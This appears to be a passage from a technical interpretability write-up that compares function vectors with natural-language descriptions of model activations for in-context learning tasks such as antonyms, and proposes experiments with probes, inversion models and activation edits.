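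A version of the secret-word test for ICL could use function vectors. Researchers would take a prompt without demonstrations, such as "common:", and run it with an antonym vector, a plural vector or no vector. An NLA would then describe the activation at the colon a few layers later. The prompt would be the same each time, so the verbalizer could not infer the task from example words. If it mentioned opposites only when the antonym vector was present, it would have read the task from what the vector changed. The activation would have to come from a layer before the model computes "rare", since the verbalizer could otherwise infer the task from "common" and its opposite.

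### How function vectors and descriptions compare

Function vectors and NLA descriptions appear to show the same separation, but they come from different parts of the computation and answer different questions.

| | Function vector | Anthropic's NLAs |
|---|---|---|
| What it is based on | The summed outputs of selected attention heads | One whole residual-stream state |
| Number of prompts | An average over many prompts for one task | One position in one text |
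| Usual depth | Inserted about a third of the way through the model | Read about two thirds of the way through |
| What researchers optimize | The choice of heads, by their effect on the right answer | The text, by how well it rebuilds the activation |
| What success shows | The vector is enough to cause the behaviour | The description can convey information that helps to rebuild the activation |
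| Why example words may be missing | Averaging dilutes them | The state lacks them, or the verbalizer drops them |

Torrielli and colleagues note that the released NLA for Llama-3.3-70B reads layer 53 of 80. In Llama 2 70B, which also has 80 layers, function vectors largely stopped working after layer 48. The NLA may therefore describe the answer instead of the task.

Causing behaviour and describing information aren't entirely separate, because researchers can also steer a model by editing a description, as they did with the rabbit in the couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt said that even numbers would be rewarded, and the model usually gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one system prompt token, and added the difference between the reconstructions from the edited and original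 descriptions to that token's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they added a random vector. The edit named no number, so it could not have worked just by making a particular answer more likely.

If both methods found the task but not the example words, this would show that information about the task is strong enough to affect the model's answers and to appear in a text description of the activation. It would not show that both had found the same representation. It would also be weak evidence that the words were absent from the activation, because averaging over prompts tends to remove them from a function vector, and an NLA can omit them with little effect on its reconstruction. Both methods could therefore miss "depart" even if every activation recorded it perfectly.

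Some disagreements between the two methods would be more informative. If descriptions often mentioned "depart" when a demonstration included it, and rarely did when another pair replaced that demonstration, the activation would have to contain some information about the word, even if little of it remained in the function vector. If the function vector induced antonyms but the descriptions never mentioned opposites, either the verbalizer had missed the task or the two methods were reading different stages of the computation.

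A fairer comparison would apply every method to the same middle-layer state from a single antonym prompt. Researchers could insert the state into a prompt without examples, train a probe to detect "depart" in it, and have an NLA for that layer describe it. If the description mentioned both opposites and "depart", they could edit each separately. Changing "opposites" to "plurals" should make the model give a plural if the task description matches something the model uses. Replacing "depart" with an unrelated word should leave the answer unchanged if the state contains "depart" but the model doesn't need it.

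### Words that remain at earlier positions

Even if the state at the final colon contained no trace of "depart", the model could still retrieve the word from its original position. Li and colleagues used Llama-based inversion models to rebuild input text from activations. They answered 26% of questions correctly from text rebuilt from a single activation and 64% from text rebuilt from all the activations in the same layer. The layer as a whole had kept much of the input that the single activation had lost.

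Whether this matters depends on what later layers retrieve. In the circuit Gao and Gao traced for arbitrary labels, attention heads copy the labels to the last token only in the upper layers. An NLA that read the last token just before then could correctly leave out the labels, although the model was about to use them. For antonyms, researchers could block the last token's attention to the demonstrations starting at a given layer. If the answers stayed correct, the last token would not need anything more from the demonstrations from that layer onward.

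The same NLA could also describe the activation at "depart" and at each token after it, to help show whether the word is missing from the final activation or only from its description. If the NLA reliably named the word at the next few tokens but never at the final colon, the omission probably wouldn't be due to a general inability to express such words. A probe trained separately at each position could then check whether the activation no longer contains the word or represents it too weakly for the verbalizer to mention.
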